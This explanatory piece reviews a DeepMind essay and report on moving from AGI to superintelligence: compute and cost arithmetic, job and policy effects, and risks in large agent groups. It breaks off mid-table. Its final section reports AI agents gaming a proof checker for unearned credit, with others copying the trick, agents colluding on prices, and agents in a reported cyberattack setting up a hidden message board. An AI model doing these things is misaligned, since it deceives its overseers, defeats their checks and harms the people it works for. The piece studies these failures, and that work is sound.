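# The risks of moving from AGI to superintelligence in Tim Genewein's November 2026 DeepMind essay

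## What the essay is and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle most intellectual tasks about as well as a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms even large organizations of experts at almost everything. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) asks how AGI might develop into ASI. Tim Genewein is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and the DeepMind Institute published his essay on 19 November 2026. He opens by claiming that the period beyond AGI is becoming a subject for empirical research and governance rather than philosophical speculation.

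The DeepMind Institute is a website for essays about a world with AGI, and it was two months old when Genewein's essay came out. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the launch for the technology news site The Next Web. The institute's three directors are Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, who is also the managing editor; Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded the lab and now chairs it; and James Manyika, the Google president in charge of research. The first essays covered subjects including economic policy, utopian thought and the monitoring of an AI's written reasoning.

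The DeepMind Institute says on its home page that its pieces are "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' own ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". Genewein's choice of which risks to discuss therefore doesn't establish which ones Google acknowledges or dismisses. The essay is still closely connected to the company, since Genewein works for the lab and the Institute's managing editor co-wrote the long report behind the essay.

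### The June report

Google DeepMind released the report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) on 12 June 2026. It has 14 authors, all affiliated with Google DeepMind, and runs to more than sixty pages. Genewein is listed first and Legg last. The others include Marcus Hutter, who devised the best-known mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent, and Allan Dafoe, known for his work on AI governance.

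Genewein and colleagues have since revised the June report, which had reached its third version by November 2026. They changed the abstract only slightly. In June they wrote that continued acceleration "could imply" that AI will change society in a series of steps rather than a single one, and they now write "would imply". They also moved recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, from third to fourth among the four routes to ASI, behind collectives of AI agents. The essay uses the revised order.

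A bigger change seems to be in the list of obstacles to progress. Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a Chinese-language summary of the first version, lists six, while the revised text has seven. The extra one is the evaluation problem, the difficulty of judging AI output that is too advanced or too plentiful for people to check. The summary may have left one out, but if its count is right, the authors added the evaluation problem after June. It is the only obstacle whose entry in the essay's overview table mentions alignment, the task of making an AI act as its developers intend.

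In the June report, Genewein and colleagues say they want to map the technical routes beyond AGI, whenever AGI arrives, and the things that could slow progress along them. They leave out legal and regulatory constraints, forecasts about robotics, and the question of how thriving humans fit into a society of advanced AIs, which they call important and difficult. They also include instructions for any AI assistant asked to summarize the report, telling it to cover the definitions, the advantages of digital intelligence, the four routes, every obstacle and the open research questions, but not dangers. They did not set out to catalog risks, which matters when checking the essay's risks against the June report.

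### AGI, ASI and the scale between them

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, a level they take from an earlier DeepMind scheme called "Levels of AGI". They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things, because current models already are. Constantin reported that the Institute's directors use a stricter definition in their launch essay, where AGI is a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and that they think today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. A system could therefore meet the June report's definition well before it met the directors' definition. Whether it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as Legg told the Financial Times in September, depends partly on which definition is used.

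ASI is a much more demanding notion. The system must be superhuman across virtually every domain of human activity, which rules out DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and its protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. For the same reason, the 2026 mathematical results cited in the revised June report, such as an AI-built proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, do not amount to ASI, even though they are far beyond what most people could do. The system must also outperform large groups of experts, not just individual ones. Genewein and colleagues chose groups because one ASI may run as millions of copies at once, and they did not want to settle whether those copies count as one individual or many.

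Defining AI by comparison with people is difficult because people keep acquiring better tools. In the extreme case, humans could match ASI at any task by inventing an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the size of the human team and the date of its tools. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated learning of 2010. They liken such a team to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also be at least ten times faster. For example, a team of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years, and the ASI would have about one year to do better.

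They also considered defining ASI as a system whose performance no longer improves with help from a large group of humans, which would probably set the bar even higher. They rejected this definition partly because readers might wrongly conclude that people would then be obsolete, even though people would still have to direct an ASI toward results they find worthwhile.

The gap between the two definitions is wide. A system that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall somewhere in the middle, where the essay makes no finer distinctions. This leaves out detail that matters when discussing risk. The definitions don't imply that the dangers begin only at the upper threshold, and a machine with expert skill in every subject, running in many copies, could do a great deal of harm while still far below the threshold for ASI.

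Both terms mark regions on one continuous scale. The authors ground it in the Legg–Hutter score, which Legg and Hutter published in 2007 and which measures an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute this score, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it to grade actual systems. They use it to argue that general intelligence comes in degrees, so that their definitions of AGI and ASI need not have sharp edges. Progress along the scale can still be jagged, with a system far ahead of people in one field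 and behind them in the next.

Universal AI, the theoretical limit of intelligence, is at the top of the scale. Hutter formalized it as an agent called AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. It revises the weights as it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. By definition, no agent can achieve a higher Legg–Hutter score. But AIXI is incomputable, so a real machine can only approximate it from below. Genewein and colleagues think the theory gives some reason to believe that today's methods could reach ASI without hitting a fundamental barrier, but they call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive.

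Their reasons for thinking that AI would not stop near the human level are more practical. An operator can copy a program with everything it has learned, move it to a better computer, speed it up, or pause it. One copy's experience can train all the others. An AI's working memory can far exceed a person's, and current models already process several books in seconds. These advantages grow with computing power, and people gain much less from faster computers than AI systems do.

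### Four pathways, and what ASI could not do

Genewein sorts the technical routes from AGI to ASI into four pathways. According to the June report, these pathways can advance in parallel, and progress on one may speed up another.

- Scaling means more computing power, more data and larger models. The quantity to watch is effective compute, the product of hardware gains, investment and algorithmic efficiency, which the June report puts at roughly tenfold growth a year; how much capability each increase buys is uncertain.
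- A paradigm shift would replace today's basic method, which trains very large neural networks to predict text and other data, with something substantially different. Such a shift is close to unforecastable, and researchers are likelier to look for one if scaling stalls.
- Agent coordination would produce ASI from many AGI-level agents that work together, either under central direction or through a market. The collective could then solve problems beyond any single member, as a research institute does.
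- Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, which may then do that work faster. Capabilities could explode, or the process could fizzle out quickly.

Others at the Institute also advocate agent coordination. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI itself may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can, so coordination would matter before AGI as well as after it.

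Genewein and colleagues call the obstacles along the pathways frictions or bottlenecks. The seven they list are a shortage of training data, runaway demand for money and natural resources, the possibility that neural networks may not be adequate, research getting harder as a field matures, an "abstraction barrier" (AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones), the evaluation problem, and a deliberate slowdown. They also describe forces that counteract each one, and they leave open how much any of the seven will matter.

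Even if none of them stops progress, ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. No signal travels faster than light, and computation uses energy. Experiments on living organisms or economies can't be sped up unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. Construction needs time and materials. Measurements have finite precision, which leaves some events unpredictable and some systems uncontrollable. Some problems require infeasible amounts of computation, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem mean that no computer can answer certain questions.

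The limits on what an ASI could do are only partly reassuring. Many of the computational limits apply to the worst case, and approximate methods often do far better in practice. Genewein and colleagues concede that the limits do not easily settle whether an ASI could cure aging, simulate a human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Similarly, we cannot tell from the speed of light whether an ASI could design a pathogen or deceive its overseers. The limits do affect how quickly the risks could grow. Chip factories and physical experiments cannot run arbitrarily fast, and Genewein and colleagues expect this to dampen any runaway cycle of self-improvement.

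### Where the risks come in

On the essay's web page, the Institute says the essay covers the "technical pathways, economic scale, and risks" of the transition, but none of the eight section headings mentions a risk. The first two sections are "The continuum of general intelligence" and "Cognitive industrialization", Genewein's term for cheap, standardized, mass-produced cognitive work done by AI. The other six are an overview of the four pathways, a section on each pathway, and "The many roads to ASI". The page's description for social media links mentions the pathways and cognitive industrialization but not the risks. The Institute files the essay under AI development rather than under its safety category.

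The directors spoke more plainly at the launch. According to Constantin, they named cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns and added a possible loss of control over future self-improving systems.

The June report has much the same outline as the essay and discusses risks within its technical sections, so headings are weak evidence of what a text contains. The report covers economic disruption under cognitive industrialization, which Genewein and colleagues expect to affect jobs, education and politics. It covers failures in agent collectives under the agent coordination pathway, where they ask how people could steer such groups and keep manipulation from spreading through them. The evaluation problem comes up under recursive self-improvement, which may stall or degenerate if nobody can check the results quickly enough. The discussion of frictions includes competitive pressure,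 which could override an attempt to slow down.

The table's entry on slowing down also lists harms: use by rogue actors, accidents, military or political abuse, and damage to society. The essay includes them as events that might delay ASI by leading governments or the public to restrain AI development.

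## Falling costs of machine thinking and the disruption of work

Disruption of work depends less on superintelligence than the essay's other risks do, because it could follow from the falling price of things AI can already do. Once machines can do some kind of thinking cheaply and in bulk, buyers stop caring which supplier they use. The work becomes a commodity, like steel or electricity, and companies automate on a large scale around it. Genewein calls this cognitive industrialization, after the industrialization of physical work. The estimate of how soon it could happen comes from a short calculation and depends on how long the inputs stay accurate.

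### The growth arithmetic

Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth rates. For six decades, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5× a year. For the past decade, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5× a year. Researchers have also kept finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation, which has the same effect as owning more hardware. Genewein and colleagues put this third gain at about 3× a year, citing studies of how much computation it takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Together the three give

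1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. At that rate effective compute grows 10 billion-fold in ten years. For every AI instance that can run today, operators could then run more instances than there are people on Earth.

Small differences in the inputs have large effects over ten years. Using the unrounded annual growth factor of 11.25 instead of 10 would give a ten-year increase of about 32 billion times instead of 10 billion. Some studies put algorithmic gains at 6× a year rather than 3×, which would make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger. Genewein and colleagues say the true growth rate could be significantly higher or lower than theirs and advise readers to look up current estimates.

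The essay's figures are slightly more conservative. According to a detailed account by the Japanese news site Gigazine, Genewein writes of over 1,000 times as many agents by 2030 and over a billion times as many within ten years. The 2030 figure matches the June report, in which the same trends multiply effective compute by 1,000 by the end of the decade. A billion-fold rise in ten years requires only about eightfold growth a year.

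Even that may be too high, because spending on hardware cannot keep growing at its recent rate for ten years. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, so for now both are ahead of the 2.5× in the calculation. But ten years at 2.5× would take Anthropic alone to about $380 trillion a year, around three times what the whole world economy now produces. Even five years would take it to nearly $4 trillion a year, which is already hard to imagine. If investment grew for five more years and then stayed level, while the other two factors kept growing at their recent rates, effective compute would grow about 330 million-fold in ten years.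 That is about a hundredth of the unrounded total and less than the essay's billion.

Epoch AI found that raw computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×. The second figure is higher because agents also depend on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. The first two factors in the June report multiply to 3.75×, which lies between these figures.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. They base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.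 With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. The comparison with employees counts only hours, and Li and Bye note that the quality of the work varies.

### The cost of a fixed task

Growth in investment lets operators run more AI, but only better hardware and algorithms make a given task cheaper. Together, they cut the cost by a factor of 4.5 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. At the rounded rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $950 after ten.

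The table shows what happens over ten years if one factor stops improving while the other two continue. It uses the unrounded rates, so its first row is more optimistic than the figures above.

| Factor that stalls | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over ten years | Cost after ten years of work that costs $1 billion today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25× | 32 billion-fold | $290 |
| Investment | 4.5× | 3.4 million-fold | $290 |
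| Hardware | 7.5× | 560 million-fold | $17,000 |
| Algorithms | 3.75× | 550,000-fold | $17 million |

The forecast of very cheap thinking therefore depends mainly on better algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving, ten years of better chips would cut the cost of a task only about 58-fold. Algorithmic progress is also harder to measure than the price of a chip, and it is the factor AI could most directly speed up by doing research itself.

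Genewein and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds even if these numbers are far off. They think some degree of cognitive industrialization is highly plausible even if the trends last only five more years. Effective compute would still have grown 100,000-fold by then, and the billion-dollar workload would cost about $1 million, which many companies could afford but most individuals could not.

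### What buyers have paid so far

Actual prices have fallen faster than 4× a year, at least by one measure. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen about 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13× a year. Prices fell 16–19× a year for mathematics and 7–10× for game-based puzzles.

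In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell 725-fold in less than 18 months. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna later matched it for four hundredths of a cent.

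The average decline of 13× a year is too fast to project over a decade, since it would cut the cost of the billion-dollar workload to less than a cent. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 75× a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7× two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The 13× average mixes new capabilities with older ones. A forecast about today's tasks has to cover the years when the capabilities they require are no longer new, so the later rate is the better guide. It is close to the 4× that Genewein and colleagues chose, but even 4× will be too optimistic if the decline keeps slowing after the second year.

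Prices can also fall more than the underlying costs do. Genewein and colleagues attribute part of the drop to competition among suppliers. Nils Lehr, who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run at a loss, so the low prices may partly reflect a subsidy.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in prices. Roodman looked for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu, at the University of Oxford, built a price index for the whole market from 21,024 posted prices and a scale of model capability estimated from benchmark scores. The index tracks the price of a token, the small chunk of text by which providers charge, at constant quality. It fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with wide uncertainty, and other ways of handling measurement error gave rates from about 29% to 59%. The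 whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices, as the average posted price rose slightly. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Buyers' behavior determines which result matters more for cognitive industrialization. If suppliers are interchangeable, as Genewein and colleagues expect, a company will switch to the cheapest model that can do the job, and its costs will follow Roodman's curve. If companies keep buying the newest model from their current provider, they will get better work for roughly the same money. At Zhu's rate, the billion-dollar workload would still cost about $6 million after ten years.

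Suppose AI can do a task today, but at a thousand times what a person would charge. If the cost fell 13× a year, AI would match the person's price after about three years. At 4× a year it would take five years, and at Zhu's 40% a year between thirteen and fourteen. The slowest rate would give workers, schools and governments much more time to prepare.

### Why cheaper tokens may not mean cheaper work

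The number of tokens used to complete a task isn't fixed, and newer models use many. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for those steps. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) measured the share of spending on generated text that went to reasoning across a range of benchmarks. The median was 94.7%, and in several runs with leading models the share was above 99%. Higher effort settings tended to add reasoning but improve accuracy only slightly.

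This may explain why Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, although the data for that part of the study are limited. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in mid-2026, and applied it to all earlier months. These measurements covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data, so Zhu says they cannot be used to test Epoch AI's result.

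*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5–10 a year, yet the cost of running the benchmarks has stayed flat or risen. People have used the savings to run larger models and get higher scores.

Genewein and colleagues accept that something like this could hold back cognitive industrialization. Much of the useful work might require more advanced AI, which might need far more computing. Today's abilities would then become cheap while the abilities employers want stayed expensive. Some evidence suggests that such premiums don't last. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that reasoning models once cost up to 83 times as much per token as other models. Within two quarters they cost about half as much as the others, largely because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model. Competition can therefore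 remove a per-token premium very quickly, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens a task uses.

When a task involves an opponent, as in cyber-defense, cheaper AI helps attackers as much as defenders, and Genewein and colleagues expect both sides to use much more of it. A bank cannot rely on last year's model, even at a thousandth of the price, if criminals are using this year's. Its security bill could therefore rise even as the price of each unit of machine work falls.

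Companies may also use the new computing capacity for other things, such as AI research or simulations that generate training data. Li and Bye's revenue estimate therefore assumes that only 20% of the hardware serves paying customers. That would still bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye don't know whether demand will grow fast enough to use all those agents. If it doesn't, the glut would hurt the companies' investors, but it would also push prices down further and make it easier to replace workers.

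### The risk to jobs, education and politics

Genewein and colleagues compare the effects they expect on jobs, education and politics to those of mechanical industrialization. They don't forecast how many jobs cheap machine work would eliminate, saying that such a forecast requires further assumptions.

They argue that none of this requires a further advance in frontier AI, and they point to work that AI has already done at great expense. Besides building the Navier–Stokes proof, AI has run tournaments between hypotheses to find new uses for existing drugs. It has translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It has also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could give an ordinary user more control than they should have, and drafted patches for them. If costs fall as they calculate, almost anyone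 could eventually launch runs like these for a few dollars. The Linux example also shows that low prices carry a risk beyond employment, since a person who finds a thousand flaws for a few dollars could exploit them instead of reporting them.

The argument is strong for work that a computer can check. A proof checker can accept or reject a mathematical proof, and a test suite can catch many of the errors in translated code. Low cost can then make up for limited ability, because an operator can run a mediocre model ten thousand times and keep the one attempt that passes.

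It is weaker for much office work, where the price of AI is often not the main obstacle. Thirty cents was already far less than an expert would charge to answer a hard science question, so the fall to a fraction of a cent did little to change employers' preferences. Unreliability is more likely to hold them back. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its capability index. None met the standard it sets for its employees. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, but making these models a thousand times cheaper would not by itself make them good enough for that work.

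Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, give another reason to doubt that low prices are enough. They argue that tests of a single AI leave out the effects of many agents together, and that the economy changes fundamentally when agents pass certain thresholds in their ability to coordinate. If they are right, cheap agents might have modest effects for years, until they can work together well, and then transform whole organizations quite suddenly. Legg also co-wrote the June report, where industrialization follows more directly from falling costs. The two accounts are compatible if coordination improves soon, but otherwise they disagree about whether today's abilities are enough.

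According to Genewein and colleagues, human work that AI cannot do would become a bottleneck. While the bottleneck lasts, the people who do that work become more valuable, because a great deal of cheap machine output is waiting for them. But each hour they take also costs their employer more, which gives the employer more reason to automate their work too.

The speed of the change would cause much of the harm. If costs fell fourfold every year, a student who started a four-year degree would graduate into a market where the machine version of a skill cost 1/256 of what it did when they enrolled. If cost was what kept AI out of that occupation, the student could not have known whether the job would still be there. The political risk also comes partly from this speed. Most households live on wages and most governments tax wages, so a rapid loss of paid work would reduce household income and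 tax revenue when people most needed help.

### Bottlenecks and early evidence from workplaces

Cheap machine work speeds up a business only as far as the remaining human work allows. For example, writing code is only one part of producing software.

Suppose that coding takes a third of the effort behind a release, and the rest goes to work AI has not sped up, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and dealing with users. Making coding three times as fast would make the whole process only about 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding were free and instantaneous, the number of releases would rise by only 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little it may help to make one task cheaper and faster when the others stay the same.

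If real software companies resemble this example, cheaper coding alone would not disrupt their jobs very quickly. The longer run is less reassuring, because AI companies are also trying to automate the rest of the process. Demand for new software may also be limited, since people have only so much time and attention. If customers don't want more of a product, a company that can make it with fewer people has a reason to employ fewer.

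Evidence from actual workplaces concerns an older kind of AI, assistants that help a person rather than agents that do whole tasks, and it shows useful savings that fall well short of an industrial revolution. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026), a report from an advisory firm, summarizes two large studies. One covered 5,172 customer-support workers, who resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI help, and the less experienced among them gained most. The other was a randomized experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 organizations. Those who used an AI assistant spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no sign that giving individuals the assistant changed how they divided the rest of their work.

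Modest savings from assistants do not rule out rapid change later. Capacity to run agents was growing more than fourfold a year, and at that rate, most of the capacity at any point comes from the previous year or two.

### Policies for the disruption

Genewein and colleagues refer readers to *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), a DeepMind Institute essay by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, for the effects on jobs. Both are economists at Google DeepMind, where Imas directs work on the economics of AGI. Their essay compares eleven policies that societies could use to manage the disruption.

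Jacobs and Imas ask how well each policy protects people's welfare and resilience to shocks. They ask separately whether it preserves people's agency and democratic power, because a government could pay everyone a comfortable income and still leave them with no say over the companies and machines that produce the wealth. They also consider how feasible each policy is and whether it would work in different scenarios.

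That last test matters because the forecasts are so uncertain. AI could take three years or fourteen to match a worker's price, and a policy designed for one case may fail badly in the other. A Google DeepMind research paper also titled *Economic Policy for AGI* starts from this problem. It covers 24 measures in labor policy, welfare and taxation, and tests them on scenarios that range from mild disruption to a theoretical limit where human labor is no longer needed. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy, one that should not prove a serious mistake whichever scenario occurs. The comparison relied on an automated evaluation by multiple AI agents, so it is better treated as a structured argument than as a result from trials with real households.

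The strategy's main element is a negative income tax. People who earn above a certain level pay tax as usual, and people below it receive a government payment that shrinks as their earnings rise. For example, with a threshold of $40,000 and a rate of 50%, a person with no earnings would receive $20,000. Someone who earned $20,000 would receive $10,000, for a total of $30,000, so working would still raise their income.

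Such a tax would do well on a least-regret test. The cost stays low if AI displaces few people, because few qualify, and payments rise automatically if it displaces many. Parliament does not have to agree on how serious the disruption is before people get help. The paper also includes targeted industrial policy to support the tax.

Funding is the weak point of a negative income tax. In the extreme scenario, almost everyone would be below the threshold and hardly anyone would pay income tax on wages, so governments would have to tax the profits of automation instead. That is difficult for a country whose companies buy their machine work from data centers abroad. A negative income tax also does little about the other harms on the list. It can replace part of a lost wage, but it does not help students decide what to study or settle who controls the systems that do the work.

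## Misinformation, manipulation and collusion among large groups of AI agents

If AI keeps getting cheaper to run, companies will be able to run very large groups of agents, which would make the agent coordination pathway more practical. According to Gigazine, Genewein sees three risks in this pathway. False information may spread through a group, by accident or because someone planted it. Agents may also manipulate one another, or collude at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve.

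Tests of a single agent are likely to miss these problems, which depend on how agents affect each other. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues likewise describe failures that "cannot be reduced to individual agents".

### How a group could reach ASI

Genewein and colleagues think that if individual AIs stop improving at about the human level while computing power keeps growing, operators could run millions of AGI agents within a few years. They cite a rough estimate that the number of agents could grow 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 agents into more than 15 million in three years. They think a large enough group would probably be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", though they don't know how large the gain would be or which tasks it would cover.

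Groups of thousands of agents already exist. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September 2026 and had an answer 88 hours later. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for one person. By the June report's definition, an ASI must beat a human team that puts in 200,000 years of work, roughly 450 times as much. Hours are a crude measure, because an agent may do far more or far less in an hour than an expert does.

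A large group of AI agents can be run from the center. Genewein and colleagues use the term "group agent", from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, for an organization with beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. A fully automated corporation could be a group agent, and its staff might all be copies of a single AI. Human companies need layers of managers partly because no boss can talk to thousands of employees. An AI chief executive could communicate with that many workers directly, and so gather information and make decisions with few layers of management.

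The alternative is a market, where agents with different skills and owners buy and sell services. Prices and auctions would steer each job toward an agent that can do it well and cheaply. A superintelligence could grow out of this trade without anyone having to design it. Genewein and colleagues add that the market as a whole might behave in ways that no participant understands. They expect both forms to exist, and focus on when each one arises and how designers can influence the outcome.

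In a centrally run group of AI agents, a false belief at the center can misdirect every member at once. A market of agents is less exposed to that, but it may have nobody with the knowledge or authority to correct an error once it has spread.

### What a multi-agent scaling law would measure

Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves as its developers add computing power, data and parameters. A multi-agent scaling law would describe how a group's performance improves as operators add agents. Genewein and colleagues want to know how this depends on the task and the form of organization, and when using extra computing power to run more agents helps more than using it for a bigger model. Researchers also have to weigh speed against total agent time. If 100 agents finish a job in a tenth of the time one agent would need, they use ten times as much agent time.

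Genewein and colleagues say that group performance might grow in proportion to size or even faster. But when the budget is fixed, they expect a growing group to lose more and more effort to coordination. They give no figures, so a simple model may help. Suppose each of N agents spends a share c of its time keeping up with each other member. The group's useful output, counted in agents working without interruption, is then

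N × (1 − c(N − 1)).

If c is 0.5%, a group of 50 does the work of about 38 uninterrupted agents, a group of 100 does the work of about 50, and a group of 150 does the work of only about 38. Output peaks when N is near 1/(2c), or 100 agents in this case. If agents could keep up with each other in a tenth of the time, output would peak at about 1,000 agents. Fast communication between AIs therefore matters a great deal, as does dividing a group into teams so that each agent has fewer colleagues to follow.

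The AI company Anthropic measured the benefits of coordination in August 2026. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. 冷眸 (2026) summarized the results in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* for the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Coordinated agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws and generated about 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw. Agents working alone found 21 flaws and generated about 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

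Most of that advantage came from searching more widely. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories that the separate agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Using both was still worthwhile, because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The coordinated agents had begun to build tools and specialize, and Anthropic predicts that such groups will eventually do better than uncoordinated agents.

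Searching for flaws suits a group because agents can look in different places without interfering with each other. When parts of a task depended on each other, adding agents did not automatically make the work more efficient. Some groups avoided conflict by dividing the work so completely that their members hardly collaborated.

According to Genewein and colleagues, collective intelligence in human groups comes mainly from people working in parallel and from specialists contributing knowledge that others lack. Today's AI groups benefit mostly from parallel work. Their specialists are often the same general model with different instructions, and it is unclear how much a group can gain from that kind of diversity.

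### Shared blind spots and fast copying

A group of copies also catches fewer mistakes than its size suggests. If five reviewers each miss one error in ten, and do so independently, all five will miss the same error only once in 100,000 cases. If the five are copies that miss exactly the same errors, the group still misses one in ten, and adding a thousand more copies would not help. Real copies are somewhere in between, because they may have different instructions and have seen different material.

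Copies of a model can also make the same choice at the same time. 冷眸 reports that agents built on one model varied little in Anthropic's tests and tended to make the same key decisions. A choice that is sensible for each agent could then cause congestion when they all make it, as a navigation app can fill a quiet street by sending every driver down it.

AI agents can easily copy what another agent has learned. This is one of the advantages of digital intelligence, but it also makes shared mistakes worse. People lose some knowledge when they pass it on, but they do so slowly enough that others have time to notice a mistake before everyone has adopted it. A perfect copy of an agent's memory includes its errors, and thousands of agents may act on them before anyone checks.

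Even an accurate record can mislead agents. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. Suppose an experienced agent skips a safety check because it knows another agent has already done it. If the log shows that the agent skipped the check but not why, agents that learn from the log may conclude that skipping the check is fine.

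### False consensus, manipulation and collusion

A group can also reach the wrong conclusion when its members together have enough information to reach the right one. Anthropic split the information needed for a decision among agents, and according to 冷眸, most groups had trouble combining it. Even the best chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information.

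Making agents more skeptical made them harder to manipulate, but also more likely to dismiss colleagues who were right to disagree with the group. No single level of trust solved both problems. Human organizations deal with this partly by trusting different people on different subjects, and 冷眸 notes that AI groups have nothing comparable yet.

Genewein and colleagues warn that manipulation could spread through "persuasion cascades", in which each agent that changes its mind helps to persuade the next. In a group of copies, an argument that persuades one agent is likely to persuade many. They also mention Byzantine influence, a term from computer science for the influence of network members that send false or inconsistent messages. In groups that include both people and agents, they worry that people may be unable to read or check the agents' messages fast enough to resist manipulation.

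AI agents can collude without communicating directly. In Anthropic's simulated markets, agents settled into price collusion through public signals alone. Regulators would find this difficult to address, because competition law usually targets agreements between companies, and here there would be none. Copies of one model may collude particularly easily, since each can predict fairly well what the others will do.

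Agents can also adopt each other's standards of behavior. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents set up a hidden message board and called themselves a "swarm". One reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it".

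### The experiment with 100 agents

According to Gigazine, Genewein illustrates the risks with an experiment he wrote up with five Google DeepMind colleagues. Davide Paglieri led the work, which came out on 3 September 2026, and the DeepMind Institute published an essay about it, *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm*. Genewein and colleagues also use the experiment in the revised June report to illustrate the evaluation problem.

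The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the researchers set out to study how a large group of agents would collaborate, not whether they would cheat. They ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked them to solve 71 mathematical problems, which tbreak says ranged from easy exercises to open questions. The agents had the same core instructions, but each had a different mathematical persona. The researchers told the agents they were peers at a scientific conference.

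The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, where the system stored every solution that passed an automatic check. Under their instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any agent that tried to get around the check would get no credit. The first agent to submit an accepted solution to a problem claimed that problem permanently.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent that was stuck discovered a flaw in the checker that let it receive credit without a real proof. Its fake solutions went into the library along with the genuine ones. Other agents looking there for useful techniques worked out what it had done and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the system had marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

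The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Dismissed the rules and cheated |
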